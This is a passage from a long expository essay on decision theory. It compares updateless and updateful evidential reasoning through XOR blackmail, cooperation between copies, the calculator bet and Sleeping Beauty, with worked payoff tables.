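So far Alice and Bob have had something in common before anyone observed anything. An observation can also link two things that were independent. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins where you can't see them. How the first lands is no evidence about how the second lands. But if a friend who has seen both tells you that they landed differently, then heads on the first means tails on the second. Each coin is now evidence about the other because what your friend told you depended on both.

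*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that argues against both EDT and CDT, builds a decision problem on this pattern. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is greedy, accurate and known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor also works out whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter, and sends her that letter only if exactly one of these is true:

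- she has termites
- she will pay

The letter explains all this. She receives it. Should she pay?

The problem is usually called XOR blackmail, after the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name because the problem isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. In his version, the predictor adds that any termites were already there and are not its doing.

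An updateful evidential agent takes the letter as given and pays. If she pays, paying is the one true item on the list, so she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she must have termites and loses $1,000,000.

Now evaluate the two policies from the prior, and suppose that the chance of termites is 1%. Whether she is the kind of person who would pay is no evidence about what is living in her walls, so the chance is 1% under either policy. What her policy does affect is when the letter arrives:

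| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter comes, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter comes, she loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

An updateless evidential agent refuses to pay and is $990 better off on average, because an agent who pays loses $1,000 in the 99% of cases where her house is fine.

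*Cheating Death in Damascus* also recommends refusing, but on different grounds. Under functional decision theory, which the paper proposes, an agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different output. A different output would change the conditions under which the predictor writes to her, but not whether she has termites. According to the paper, the case is fatal to EDT because EDT treats a "spurious" correlation as a reason to act. This objection applies to the updateful version. An updateless EDT agent refuses without any theory of which correlations are spurious, because under the prior her policy and the termites are uncorrelated.

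### Who gets the letter

Of the people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Defenders of EDT could cite this difference in favor of paying, just as they cite the wealth of one-boxers in favor of one-boxing.

But suppose a thousand households would pay and another thousand would refuse, and ten in each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 990 payers without termites and collects $990,000. It also writes to the ten refusers with termites and collects nothing. The refusers who get letters look unlucky only because the predictor writes to refusers exactly when they have termites. Across all households, including those that got no letter, the refusers do better as a group.

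The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for this result to hold. If it is right 99% of the time about both payers and refusers, a woman who holds the letter has about a 0.01% chance of termites if she pays and a 50% chance if she refuses. An updateful agent pays even if the predictor is only 52% accurate, because the damage would cost a thousand times the demand. Even a small difference in the chance of termites therefore outweighs the $1,000.

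The law of total covariance still holds, although the letter seems to create a correlation where there was none. Suppose the woman initially thinks she is as likely to be a payer as a refuser. If the letter comes, being a payer is perfect evidence that she has no termites. If it doesn't come, being a payer is perfect evidence that she has them, since the predictor sends no letter when both things on the list are true or neither is. The two covariances are equal and opposite, so their average is zero, as it was before. But she only has a decision to make if the letter comes, and in that case paying looks like good news, so the cancellation doesn't help an agent that updates before deciding.

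### Whether she is inside the prediction

An evidential agent might be able to refuse without giving up updating. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, begins by asking how the predictor knows what she will do. If the predictor simulates her, the simulated woman must also seem to be holding a letter and be unable to tell that she is in a simulation, or the simulation wouldn't show what the real woman does. So a woman holding the letter can't be sure whether she is real or simulated. Treutlein writes that this makes her reasoning "more updateless".

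Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation in which she reads the letter, and the simulated woman cares about the real woman's money. Then somebody reads the letter whether or not the house has termites. If she rules out only the worlds in which nobody has her experience, reading the letter rules out neither possibility, and the chance of termites stays at 1% whether she pays or refuses. Like the updateless agent, she expects to lose $10,990 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses, so she refuses.

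She could instead treat such evidence by giving more weight to worlds that contain more people with her experience. If she pays and the house is sound, both the simulated and the real woman read the letter, so that world counts double. If she refuses, the world with termites counts double instead. The chance of termites is then about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses. Her expected loss is about $6,000 if she pays and $19,800 if she refuses, so she pays. Uncertainty about whether she is in a simulation therefore isn't enough to make her refuse, because her choice also depends on how she reasons about that uncertainty.

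The same idea has better support in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see the million before choosing. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers a case in which the two main rules for this kind of uncertainty both give a probability of two thirds that the agent is in a simulation. A simulated agent who takes one box causes the real one to find the million. Even a small chance of being simulated would be enough to make one-boxing worthwhile, because the million is a thousand times what the other box holds.

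Both arguments work only if the predictor uses simulation and the simulated agent cares what happens to the real one. Neither condition is part of the termite problem as *Cheating Death in Damascus* states it. In another of the paper's examples, Death predicts where people will be by looking them up in an appointment book. If the termite predictor also relied on a written record, say of how the woman had answered such letters before, she would have no reason to wonder whether she was being simulated. An updateful evidential agent would then again compare $1,000 with $1,000,000, and would pay.

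## Why does an updateless agent keep the earlier weight?

The woman who refuses to pay when she gets the termite letter judges "pay if the letter comes" by the probabilities she had before it came. That phrase describes both her response to one observation and her whole policy, since no other observation in the story calls for a decision. When several possible observations call for decisions, a response to one of them is only part of a policy, and it matters which of the two the agent evaluates.

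### Act, response and policy

Suppose that an agent has observed o and is considering act a. An evidential agent could condition on any of three suppositions:

- the act: "I have observed o and I do a", which gives E[U | a, o]
- the response: "I respond to o with a", which gives E[U | π(o) = a]
- the policy: "I respond to every observation as f prescribes", which gives E[U | π = f]

An updateful agent evaluates acts. Supposing the act means supposing that o has happened, so the agent excludes every world without o. But a response can be a fact about an agent who never observes o, just as someone can be disposed to return a lost wallet without ever finding one. An agent that evaluates responses by its prior therefore still counts worlds in which it observes something else. An agent that evaluates policies also counts those worlds, but chooses all its responses together.

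Dai's first algorithm, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, evaluated responses. He assumed that choosing one good response at a time would produce the best policy, but later found a case where it doesn't.

### Two numbered copies

Omega, the infallible being who runs many of these thought experiments, tells an agent, "I have just copied you." One copy has the number 1 and the other has the number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

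Suppose the agent sees that its number is 1 and evaluates its possible responses. It needs to know what responding to "1" with A would indicate about its response to "2". If A indicates A, then by symmetry B indicates B. The copies would then always match and never win anything, so this can't be the right answer. If A indicates B, then by symmetry B indicates A. The agent then expects $10 from either option and may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way, finds the same tie and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

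Dai's repair was to have the agent put its number aside at first and compare the four possible policies:

| Response to "1" | Response to "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two rows are still tied, so the agent still needs a fixed rule to break the tie, such as taking whichever comes first. Both copies apply that rule to the same list, so they choose the same policy. Each then looks up its own number in that policy, and they choose differently. The copies need the same policy but different responses, so breaking ties the same way makes them fail in the first version and succeed in the second.

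McAllister writes the repaired rule as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where f is a mapping from inputs to outputs, E is a possible history of the world, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the algorithm implements f. The input appears nowhere in the formula. Once the agent has found the best mapping and stored it, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

Evaluating responses can succeed here if the agent's prior favours one way of choosing differently. Suppose it leans a little towards matching 1 with A and 2 with B, as many people's would, giving that policy a probability of 0.4 and each of the other three 0.2. Then A is worth $6.67 and B is worth $5 for copy 1, while B is worth $6.67 and A is worth $5 for copy 2, so they choose differently and win. This works only because of the lean, and Dai wanted an algorithm that would solve this problem and every other one it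 might face. An agent that compares policies doesn't need its prior to lean in this way.

This works only if the other player is a copy, or at least breaks ties the same way. If Omega labels two differently built agents with a spade and a club, one agent may put spades first and the other clubs. Both can see that they should choose a policy that separates the two symbols, but comparing the policies doesn't determine which one.

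### A dilemma played in turns

The copies in Dai's case want the same thing, but Alice and Bob don't, so we can use a version of the $1-for-$3 dilemma in which they move one after the other. A fair coin decides who goes first, and the second mover sees the first mover's choice before choosing.

A policy now has three parts: what to do when moving first, what to do after seeing the other pay, and what to do after seeing the other keep the dollar. That makes eight policies. One of them is to reciprocate, which means paying when moving first and copying the other's move when moving second.

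Alice starts out with a probability of 0.8 that Bob has the same policy as she does, whatever hers is. Otherwise he always defects, unless Alice always defects, in which case he reciprocates.

If Alice reciprocates and Bob does too, each pays and each ends up with $2. If Bob always defects, she loses $1 when she moves first and nothing when she moves second, an average loss of $0.50. Her policy is therefore worth 0.8 × $2 − 0.2 × $0.50, or $1.50. The same method gives the rest:

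| Alice's policy | If Bob shares it (0.8) | If he doesn't (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocate | $2.00 | −$0.50 | $1.50 |
| Always cooperate | $2.00 | −$1.00 | $1.40 |
| Cooperate only when first | $1.00 | −$0.50 | $0.70 |
| Always defect | $0.00 | $1.50 | $0.30 |

None of the other four policies is worth more than $0.70, so an updateless Alice reciprocates.

Now suppose that Alice is updateful and that the coin has made her the second mover. She sees Bob's choice before she makes her own, so her d is 0 and she defects whatever he did. If Bob knows she reasons this way, he expects that paying would cost him a dollar for no return, so he defects too. Two updateful agents who understand each other therefore both get nothing.

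The updateless Alice's reason to pay Bob back comes from the cases where she moves first. The two policies, reciprocating and cooperating only when moving first, differ only in how she responds to a payment. By her prior, the probability that she moves second and Bob shares her policy, and so has paid her, is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Paying him back then costs her $1, or $0.40 on average. But if Bob shares her policy, he also pays her back when she moves first. That is worth $3 with the same probability, or $1.20 on average. The difference is $0.80, which is the whole gap between $1.50 and $0.70.

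When Bob's payment arrives, Alice learns that she is the second mover. If she updates, she drops the $1.20 from her calculation, because it belongs to a world in which the coin landed the other way. If she is updateless, she keeps it at its original weight. Her response is evidence about whether Bob would have paid her back in that world, but not about whether he paid in this one, which she can already see.

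A reciprocating Alice might meet two kinds of Bob, and only the kind who shares her policy ever pays. His payment therefore raises her probability that he is like her from 0.8 to 1. Oddly, an updateful Alice can be certain that Bob thinks as she does and still have no evidential reason to pay him.

If an agent works from prior probabilities but evaluates one response at a time, how well it does depends on what it expects of itself. Suppose Alice treats her responses as independent of each other, thinks she has only a 10% chance of paying when she moves first, and would keep her dollar after a refusal. Paying Bob back then looks worth $0.15, and not paying him back looks worth $0.34. The first figure is low because someone who would return a payment but never makes one gets nothing from people like herself, who never pay first either. Paying back looks better only if she is at least 27% confident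 that she would pay when moving first. She could fix this by working out what to do when moving first before considering what to do when moving second, but then she is already combining responses into policies.

### What the agent ignores

In the dilemma with turns, the updateful Alice does the same thing whatever she sees. The updateless Alice pays if Bob paid and keeps her dollar if he didn't, which is worth $0.10 more than always cooperating.

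Her policy can respond to Bob's move in any way, but seeing his move doesn't lower the weight she gives to the correlation between her policy and his. She chose her policy before Bob did anything, using the weight set by the prior.

Keeping the earlier weight doesn't commit Alice to cooperating with people who turn out to be nothing like her. Finnveden's button, for example, reveals whether she has total influence over Bob or none. Always paying is worth $1.25 on average, while paying only if she learns she has total influence is worth $1.75, the average of $2.00 and $1.50. So an updateless Alice who learns that Bob's choice has nothing to do with hers keeps her dollar, just as an updateful one would. Her response to bad news isn't evidence about what Bob does in the worlds where the news is good, so paying after bad news would lose her the dollar without any gain in those worlds. In the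 dilemma with turns, there is such a gain.

### Stepping back from the postal worker

In the first part of Oesterheld's argument, the players in Hofstadter's game change their answers to D at the post office after hearing that nearly everyone else would defect. The second part, subtitled "taking a step back", begins with a case where the harmful information is about the world instead of other players. Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid after tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the money.

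Someone who could commit in advance to paying should do so, because the commitment is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. Once they know that the coin landed tails, keeping the $100 looks better. An earlier commitment would have kept that knowledge from changing their decision.

Oesterheld thinks the same protection is available at the post office. If all the players commit to sending C whatever the postal worker says, a forecast of mass defection can no longer cause mass defection. So a player who commits before hearing the forecast has reason to expect a better forecast, provided that the commitment is evidence that the others commit too. If all twenty commit, they get $38 each, whereas a player who switched to D in the original story got about $7.

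A person can't make a separate commitment in advance about every postal worker they might meet. Oesterheld's general solution is for the agent to do, in each situation, what it would have committed itself to doing before it had the information. This usually doesn't change what the agent does. Someone who bites into a foul apple throws it away, which is what they would have planned to do beforehand. But an agent that had always reasoned this way would send C after the bad forecast, without ever having made a commitment about postal workers.

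This argument depends on the assumption that a player's commitment is evidence that the others commit too. Suppose a committed player hears that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. That is very unlikely if the forecasts are reliable and the players' policies are closely correlated, so the obvious explanation is that the policies are less correlated than assumed. An updateful player would draw that conclusion and send D. An updateless player still sends C if the prior made that the better policy, and objections to acting from the prior start to have force in this case.

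Christiano makes a related claim about a dilemma with higher stakes. Two civilisations meet once through a wormhole, and one person from each must choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating carries a 1% risk of dying, while defecting exposes the other person to a 2% risk. Christiano measures correlation as Finnveden does, by how much more likely the other person is to cooperate if you cooperate than if you defect. For someone who cares only about their own survival, cooperation is worthwhile if that difference is above one half. If you value the other person's survival at 0.2 of your own, a difference of 0.3 is enough to break even.

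He thinks the difference is hard to estimate and may well be extremely small, because things the players have already seen, such as other people playing prisoner's dilemmas, screen off much of it. But he expects the effective correlation to be larger, perhaps much larger, for an updateless evidential agent. (He also holds that altruistic agents should be updateless, partly because he thinks updating counts the same evidence twice.)

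In the model with the unknown t, Alice's d dropped from 0.64 to 0.08 after she saw two cooperators. An updateless Alice keeps using 0.64, as long as her response to seeing two cooperators is as good a sample of t as an uninformed choice would have been.

Christiano also considers a person whose counterpart tries to predict them and cooperates only if it expects cooperation. He thinks an updateful agent's choice to cooperate can't raise the counterpart's estimate of their cooperating by much, because that estimate also depends on the agent's past behaviour and the counterpart's experience of similar people. He is less sure about an updateless agent, and thinks an effect above one half is "not crazy". These are guesses, and he says the basic picture could be completely wrong.

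### Counterparts who are not exact copies

An updateless agent can ask what its policy indicates, or what would follow if its algorithm returned a different policy. Functional decision theory relies on the second question, which is about a logical counterfactual. When two agents run exactly the same algorithm, both questions lead to cooperation, because both agents cooperate if the algorithm returns "cooperate".

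Sylvester Kollin, who writes about updateless decision theories, argues that the two questions have different answers for any agents we might actually meet. Real agents don't compute the ideal policy. They approximate it by sampling a few possibilities, using rules of thumb and stopping when they run out of time. Two agents aiming at the same ideal will do this differently, so strictly speaking they run different algorithms. If one had returned a different output, the other's output would not have changed. An agent that goes by logical counterfactuals therefore reasons like a causal agent and defects. An agent that goes by conditional probabilities can still treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, because both approximations depend on the same ideal.

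Kollin's picture is easy to put into numbers. Suppose the ideal policy is equally likely to be "pay" or "keep", and that each agent independently manages to follow it with probability a. Then

p = a² + (1 − a)²

q = 2a(1 − a)

d = p − q = (2a − 1)²

In the $1-for-$3 dilemma, d has to exceed one third, so each agent has to get the ideal answer right about 79% of the time. If a is 0.9, d is 0.64. This is the same figure as in the model with t because the two models are the same, with the ideal answer here in place of the unknown bias.

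So it has the same weakness. An agent that has worked out for certain what the ideal policy is knows t, so its success or failure in following that policy gives it no further evidence about the other agent. Kollin allows for this by requiring that nothing screens off the correlation. In practice, the agents must either still be unsure what the ideal policy is or be updateless about that too, which is much stranger than being updateless about a coin.

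Defenders of logical counterfactuals have several replies. One is that the two agents might use the same approximation. Kollin thinks this is too improbable to help, because there are endless ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the link between the agents. Another is that both agents might compute the ideal answer exactly when a problem is easy, as the prisoner's dilemma is. He finds this somewhat plausible but fragile in much the same way. A third is that agents might converge on an obvious way to approximate. That would also strengthen the correlation, he says, so it helps the evidential version at least as much.

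One of his readers made the better objection that he takes the logical diagrams too literally. They are practical models, so an agent can draw one that treats two close approximations as one algorithm, which would restore cooperation. But the agent then has to decide how close is close enough, and a yes-or-no answer is cruder than a conditional probability, which can take any value from 0 to 1.

Kollin's conclusion is for people who already want an updateless agent to cooperate with similar but not identical agents. He doesn't claim to have shown that the evidential version is correct. Each theory does best by its own standard, and he knows of no neutral one. He also concedes that agents designed to start from different basic principles may be only weakly correlated, in which case conditional probabilities won't produce cooperation either.

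### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Academic philosophy has a version of the updateless agent that doesn't mention algorithms. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) responds to a defence of standard decision theory by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. They had described agents for whom following the theory leads to disaster because they can't bind themselves to a plan, and had argued that this is not the theory's fault. Meacham thinks this amounts to saying that the agents would be fine in a different situation.

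One of his examples, taken from Arntzenius, shows the problem for an updateful evidential agent. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether its bet will win. Betting on the Red Sox wins more if the agent hears "win" and loses less if it hears "lose", so the agent bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to lose $7 over the series. If it bet on the Yankees every time, it would expect to gain $7.

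Meacham's alternative is for the agent to do what it would have bound itself to do, if it had been able to. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that assigns an available act to every decision problem, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current probabilities, its utilities and its options. The "cohesive expected utility" of a strategy s is

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) · iu(w)

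where w runs over possible worlds and iu gives the agent's initial utilities. In the evidential version, ic(w : s) is the agent's initial probability for w, conditional on its following s. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to the problem in front of it. In the baseball case, that is a bet on the Yankees.

This is very nearly updateless EDT. The agent doesn't need willpower or a prior plan. What it has learned still affects what it does, because its current probabilities are part of the decision problem that the strategy responds to. But those probabilities don't affect which strategy is best.

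Meacham has to explain whose initial probabilities his formula uses. The agent's first ever beliefs are an awkward choice, since there is no obvious reason to defer to a newborn's opinions. He prefers the probabilities the agent ought to have with no evidence, but also mentions using the initial probabilities of an ideal person in the agent's situation. The choice matters a great deal for Alice. If her prior is the one she held last week, after a lifetime of watching people like Bob, it may already lack most of the correlation.

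Meacham also sketches a global version, in which the agent evaluates a strategy for every possible agent at once. It suits Dai's numbered copies, who want the same outcome, but not Alice and Bob. If Alice can pick a strategy for both of them and cares only about her own money, she will pick the one where Bob pays and she doesn't. Bob will pick the reverse. Each then follows their own part of the strategy they picked, so both defect.

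Oesterheld has a character called Dennis who tries something similar without a global theory. Dennis would like the rational policy in Hofstadter's game to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". He likes this policy because it benefits him, but each of the other players has a corresponding reason to exempt themselves instead. Dennis adopting his policy is therefore evidence that a player called Dana will adopt "cooperate, unless your name is Dana". An agent that conditions on its own policy has to take this into account, so it can't count on everyone else to cooperate while it defects.

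### How much correlation is enough?

The dilemma with turns came with a probability of 0.8 that Bob shares Alice's policy, which is generous. To see how much of it she needs, consider only the decision to pay Bob back, and assume that she pays when she moves first. Let s be the probability that Bob pays when he moves first, and assume that it is the same whether or not she would pay him back. Let D be the amount by which her being someone who pays back raises the probability that Bob is too. Each of them is equally likely to move first, so by her prior the policy of paying back costs s/2 dollars and brings in 3D/2. She should adopt it when

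3D > s

If Bob is sure to pay when he moves first, D has to be above one third for Alice to pay, the same threshold as when they moved simultaneously. If s is 0.8, D has to be above about 0.27. D was 0.8 in the worked case, so Alice would still have paid with a much weaker correlation.

But even if Alice and Bob are very alike in the original dilemma, where neither sees the other's move, and both pay, they might not both pay after the other's dollar has already arrived. Updateful and updateless evidential agents differ at exactly this point, so D depends heavily on whether Bob is updateless. If he is certain to be updateful, he never pays Alice back, whatever she is like, and D is 0. He also doesn't pay when he moves first if he doubts that she'll pay him back. Reciprocating would then lose her $0.50 on average and always defecting would lose her nothing, so an updateless Alice defects.

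Differences in what the two agents observe can also weaken D. Alice's response to a payment is good evidence about Bob's response to one, but may be poor evidence about how he'd respond to something she has never had to consider.

Oesterheld doesn't expect strong correlations in practice. Even if he received one of Hofstadter's letters, he writes, he wouldn't think his choice settled the others' choices with near certainty, and most agents in the real world aren't close copies of each other. Still, he doubts that only close copies correlate at all. Two agents can share a decision theory even if they have very different values and work out conditional probabilities differently, and Alice only needs Bob to agree with her on whether to return a payment that has already arrived.

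## Does updating make an evidential agent count its evidence twice?

Christiano bases his claim that updating counts the same evidence twice on a bet about arithmetic rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Alice lost evidential influence over Bob when she learned about others. The agent in Christiano's case keeps its influence over its copies, but it gives too much weight to what it learned and accepts a bet that loses money.

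### The calculator bet

In *EDT with updating double counts*, Christiano considers a mathematical statement X that he hasn't worked out, such as that one large number is a square modulo another. He gives X a probability of 50%, then consults a calculator that errs at random 1% of the time. It shows "true". Someone offers him a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. Christiano thinks he should clearly bet as someone 99% confident in X would, which makes this a terrible bet. A lone bettor's expected return is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

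Now suppose that the universe is so large that N copies of the agent face this decision, each with its own calculator, and that the agent cares about the total money they all make. The copies whose calculators showed "true" are in exactly its position, so they bet if and only if it does. An updateful evidential agent reasons in three steps:

1. The calculator shows "true" with probability 0.99 if X is true and 0.01 if X is false. The agent's probability for X therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.99.
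2. If X is true, 0.99N calculators show "true", and the copies holding them win $0.99N between them. If X is false, only 0.01N show "true", and those copies lose $10N.
3. The expected total from betting is 0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N, or about +$0.88N.

So it takes the bet. An updateless agent skips the first step and weights both outcomes by the prior:

0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N ≈ −$4.5N

The agent refuses to bet. On average half the copies see "true", so each copy that bets would lose $9.01, the same as the lone bettor.

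If the loss is L dollars instead of $1,000, the updateful agent is indifferent when 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.01 × 0.01 × L, so L is 9,801. The updateless agent is indifferent when 0.99 = 0.01 × L, so L is 99. The first figure is the square of the second because the updateful agent applies the calculator's 99-to-1 evidence for X twice, once to its belief and again to the number of copies who got the same answer. It therefore bets as if it were 99.99% sure of X.

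### What the result depends on

Christiano assumes an agent that values everyone's winnings equally, has many copies in the universe, handles uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty, and updates before it compares actions.

The result holds only if the agent cares about its copies' winnings. If it cares only about its own dollar, it refuses the bet, as the lone bettor does.

The size of the universe affects only how large the mistake is. Suppose there are M other copies. An agent that saw "true" expects 1 + 0.99M bettors, itself included, if X is true, and 1 + 0.01M if X is false. It therefore breaks even at odds of

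99 × (1 + 0.99M) / (1 + 0.01M) to 1

The odds are 99 to 1 with no other copies, about 195 to 1 with one other copy, and about 4,900 to 1 with 99 others. They approach 9,801 to 1 as the number of other copies, M, grows.

The assumption about mathematics is needed only because X is a mathematical statement. Christiano chose a mathematical statement because it is either true for all the copies or false for all of them, but a statement about an unknown physical constant would also work.

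He therefore gives up the remaining assumption, updating. He doesn't think an evidential agent can avoid the other use of the calculator's answer. If the agent cares about the total and expects its copies to choose as it does, EDT requires it to give twice the weight to a world with twice as many copies.

Experience wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake. One of Christiano's readers imagines training many identical copies of a reinforcement-learning program and rewarding each copy according to the group's total earnings. Each copy learns to repeat whatever earned it reward. In each round, the trainer offers bets either to the copies that saw "true" or to those that saw "false". When a bet goes well, 0.99N copies learn from it, and when it goes badly, only 0.01N do. So the average copy that receives an offer is rewarded for betting, even though the group loses about $4.5N a round.

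### Copies who saw the opposite answer

Christiano left out the copies whose calculators showed "false" because he thought they made no difference to the outcome, but some of his readers disagreed. Suppose each of those copies can bet against X at the same stakes, and does so if and only if the agent bets on X. Whether X is true or false, 0.99N copies win $1 each and 0.01N lose $1,000 each, for a total of −$9.01N. The agent's probability for X therefore no longer matters, and the break-even odds are again 99 to 1.

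The reader who worked this out concluded that the agent in the original case is right to bet, because the copies who would have lost when X is true are no longer betting. But the copies who would have won when X is false aren't betting either, and the bet still loses $4.5N by the prior. Another reader drew the better lesson that an agent who started with even odds on X should expect the copies who saw "false" to reason as it does, and so should count them too.

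This repair works only if those copies are also offered a bet. If the bookmaker approaches only the copies who saw "true", there are no other copies to count, and the updateful agent again accepts any odds up to 9,801 to 1. The updateless agent accepts odds only up to 99 to 1 in both versions.

### Beliefs about where one is

Another possible repair is to change the first step. In a large universe, somebody was bound to see "true" whether or not X is true. What the agent learned is that it is one of the copies who did, and philosophers disagree about what follows from this kind of self-locating information. DiGiovanni compares three rules in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. Each starts from the prior probability of a possible world and multiplies it by a different factor, after which the agent rescales the results to add up to 1:

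| Rule | Factor |
|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption (SIA) | The number of observers in that world who see what I see |
| Self-sampling assumption (SSA), maximal reference class | The fraction of all observers in that world who see what I see |
| SSA, minimal reference class | 1 if anyone in that world sees what I see, otherwise 0 |

A reference class is the group from which an agent regards itself as a random pick. Under either of the first two rules, the agent with the calculator becomes 99% confident in X. Under the third it stays at 50%, because both worlds contain somebody who saw "true". (The woman with the termite letter, when she thought she might be a simulation, refused to pay under the third rule and paid under SIA.)

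A causal agent counts only its own bet, since its choice has no effect on its copies. The break-even odds for the calculator bet are therefore:

| | Probability of X stays at 50% | Probability of X rises to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Causal agent | 1 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Evidential agent | 99 to 1 | 9,801 to 1 |

The agent gets the right odds when it uses the calculator's answer exactly once. A causal agent has to use the answer when it forms its belief, while an evidential agent already uses it when it counts its copies.

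Philosophers found the same pattern in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer one half, because she was sure to wake in either case. "Thirders" answer one third, because tails leads to two awakenings and heads to only one.

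*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* gives a simple case in which an evidential thirder makes the wrong choice. Each time Beauty wakes, she chooses Left or Right. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads. Right pays 2 if it landed tails, for a total of 4 because she then wakes on two days. Before the coin toss, always choosing Left is worth 2.5 and always choosing Right is worth 2. An evidential thirder who has just woken values Left at 1/3 × 5, or about 1.67, and Right at 2/3 × 4, or about 2.67, so she chooses Right. She has counted the second awakening twice, once in her probability for tails and once in the payoff. An evidential halfer counts it only in the payoff and chooses Left.

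Causal halfers make the opposite mistake and never count the second awakening. Christopher Hitchcock showed this with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time and that together guarantee a loss. As Conitzer (2015) explains in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Beauty can pay 15 on Sunday for a bet that pays 30 on tails, and 10 on each awakening for a bet that pays 20 on heads. If she takes them all, she loses 5 however the coin lands. A causal halfer regards each bet as fair, and slightly higher payoffs would make her want them. An evidential halfer turns down the bet offered on awakening, because she expects to lose 10 twice if the coin landed tails.

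So the best answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem may depend on which theory of choice is right. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers against Hitchcock's betting case by arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the problem.

### Pairings that fit the best policy

Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that evidential halfers and causal thirders are both safe from Dutch books, provided that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Oesterheld and Conitzer later compared the two pairings more generally, asking when "de se" choice, made by an agent unsure where in a situation they are, agrees with the policy that looked best beforehand. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) restates the result for one-player games in which the player may forget earlier moves.

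They define the two kinds of belief for a player who finds herself in a situation I that may come up more than once:

- generalised thirding: P(I am at moment h) = P(h occurs) / expected number of times I comes up
- generalised double halving: P(history z | I) = P(z) / P(I comes up at least once), for any history z that includes I

Double halvers get their name from keeping the probability of heads at one half both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday. Their rule excludes only histories in which I never occurs, so it plays the same role as the minimal reference class.

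A policy is stable if the player never has a reason to depart from it while following it. The policy that is best by the prior is always stable for an evidential double halver. Any policy that is stable for her is also stable for a causal thirder, so the policy that is best by the prior is stable for both.

But neither pairing guarantees it. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a player earns 5 for going left, then right, then choosing X. She earns 1 for going right at once and then choosing Y, and nothing for any other sequence. She can't tell a first turn from a second, and when she chooses between X and Y she doesn't know how she got there. Her best policy is to toss a coin at each turn and then choose X, which is worth 5 × 1/4, or 1.25. If her policy is instead to go right and choose Y, it is worth 1. Switching only to X would earn her nothing, and adding only a chance of going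 left would lower her expected winnings. An evidential double halver therefore has no reason to change either part alone and stays with the inferior policy. An agent that compares whole policies by its prior would change both parts together.

A causal thirder can settle on an even worse policy. If she plans to take a third option that ends the game with nothing, she has no reason to change her policy, because she needs one left turn and one right turn to earn the 5, and no single turn will earn it. An evidential player in the same position would switch to tossing a coin, because she expects that whatever method she chooses now, she will use at every turn.

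Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the causal pairing to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time. They model it as tossing a coin, filling the opaque box at random if the coin lands heads and simulating the agent if it lands tails. On tails, the agent therefore chooses twice, once in the simulation and once for real. A thirder gives a probability of one third to being in the simulation, where taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. Taking one box then comes out ahead by

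1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

Multiplying this by 1.5, the expected number of choices, gives $499,000, which equals the one-boxing policy's advantage under the prior ($750,000 against $251,000).

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, whether or not that thing is an actual simulation. They show that some rule of this kind makes a causal agent's choices fit the best prior policy whenever the behaviour of the agent's dependants changes smoothly with the agent's action probabilities. If that behaviour can jump, there are problems in which no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the choices fit.

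### White rooms and black rooms

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty always wakes with the same information. The part of Oesterheld and Conitzer's result that concerns evidential decision theory assumes that a choice in one situation is no evidence about choices in another. Conitzer's Dutch book uses a case in which both assumptions fail.

Experimenters wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, again erasing her memory in between. A fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her bet 1, which costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her bet 2, which costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour. The four possible sequences are equally likely:

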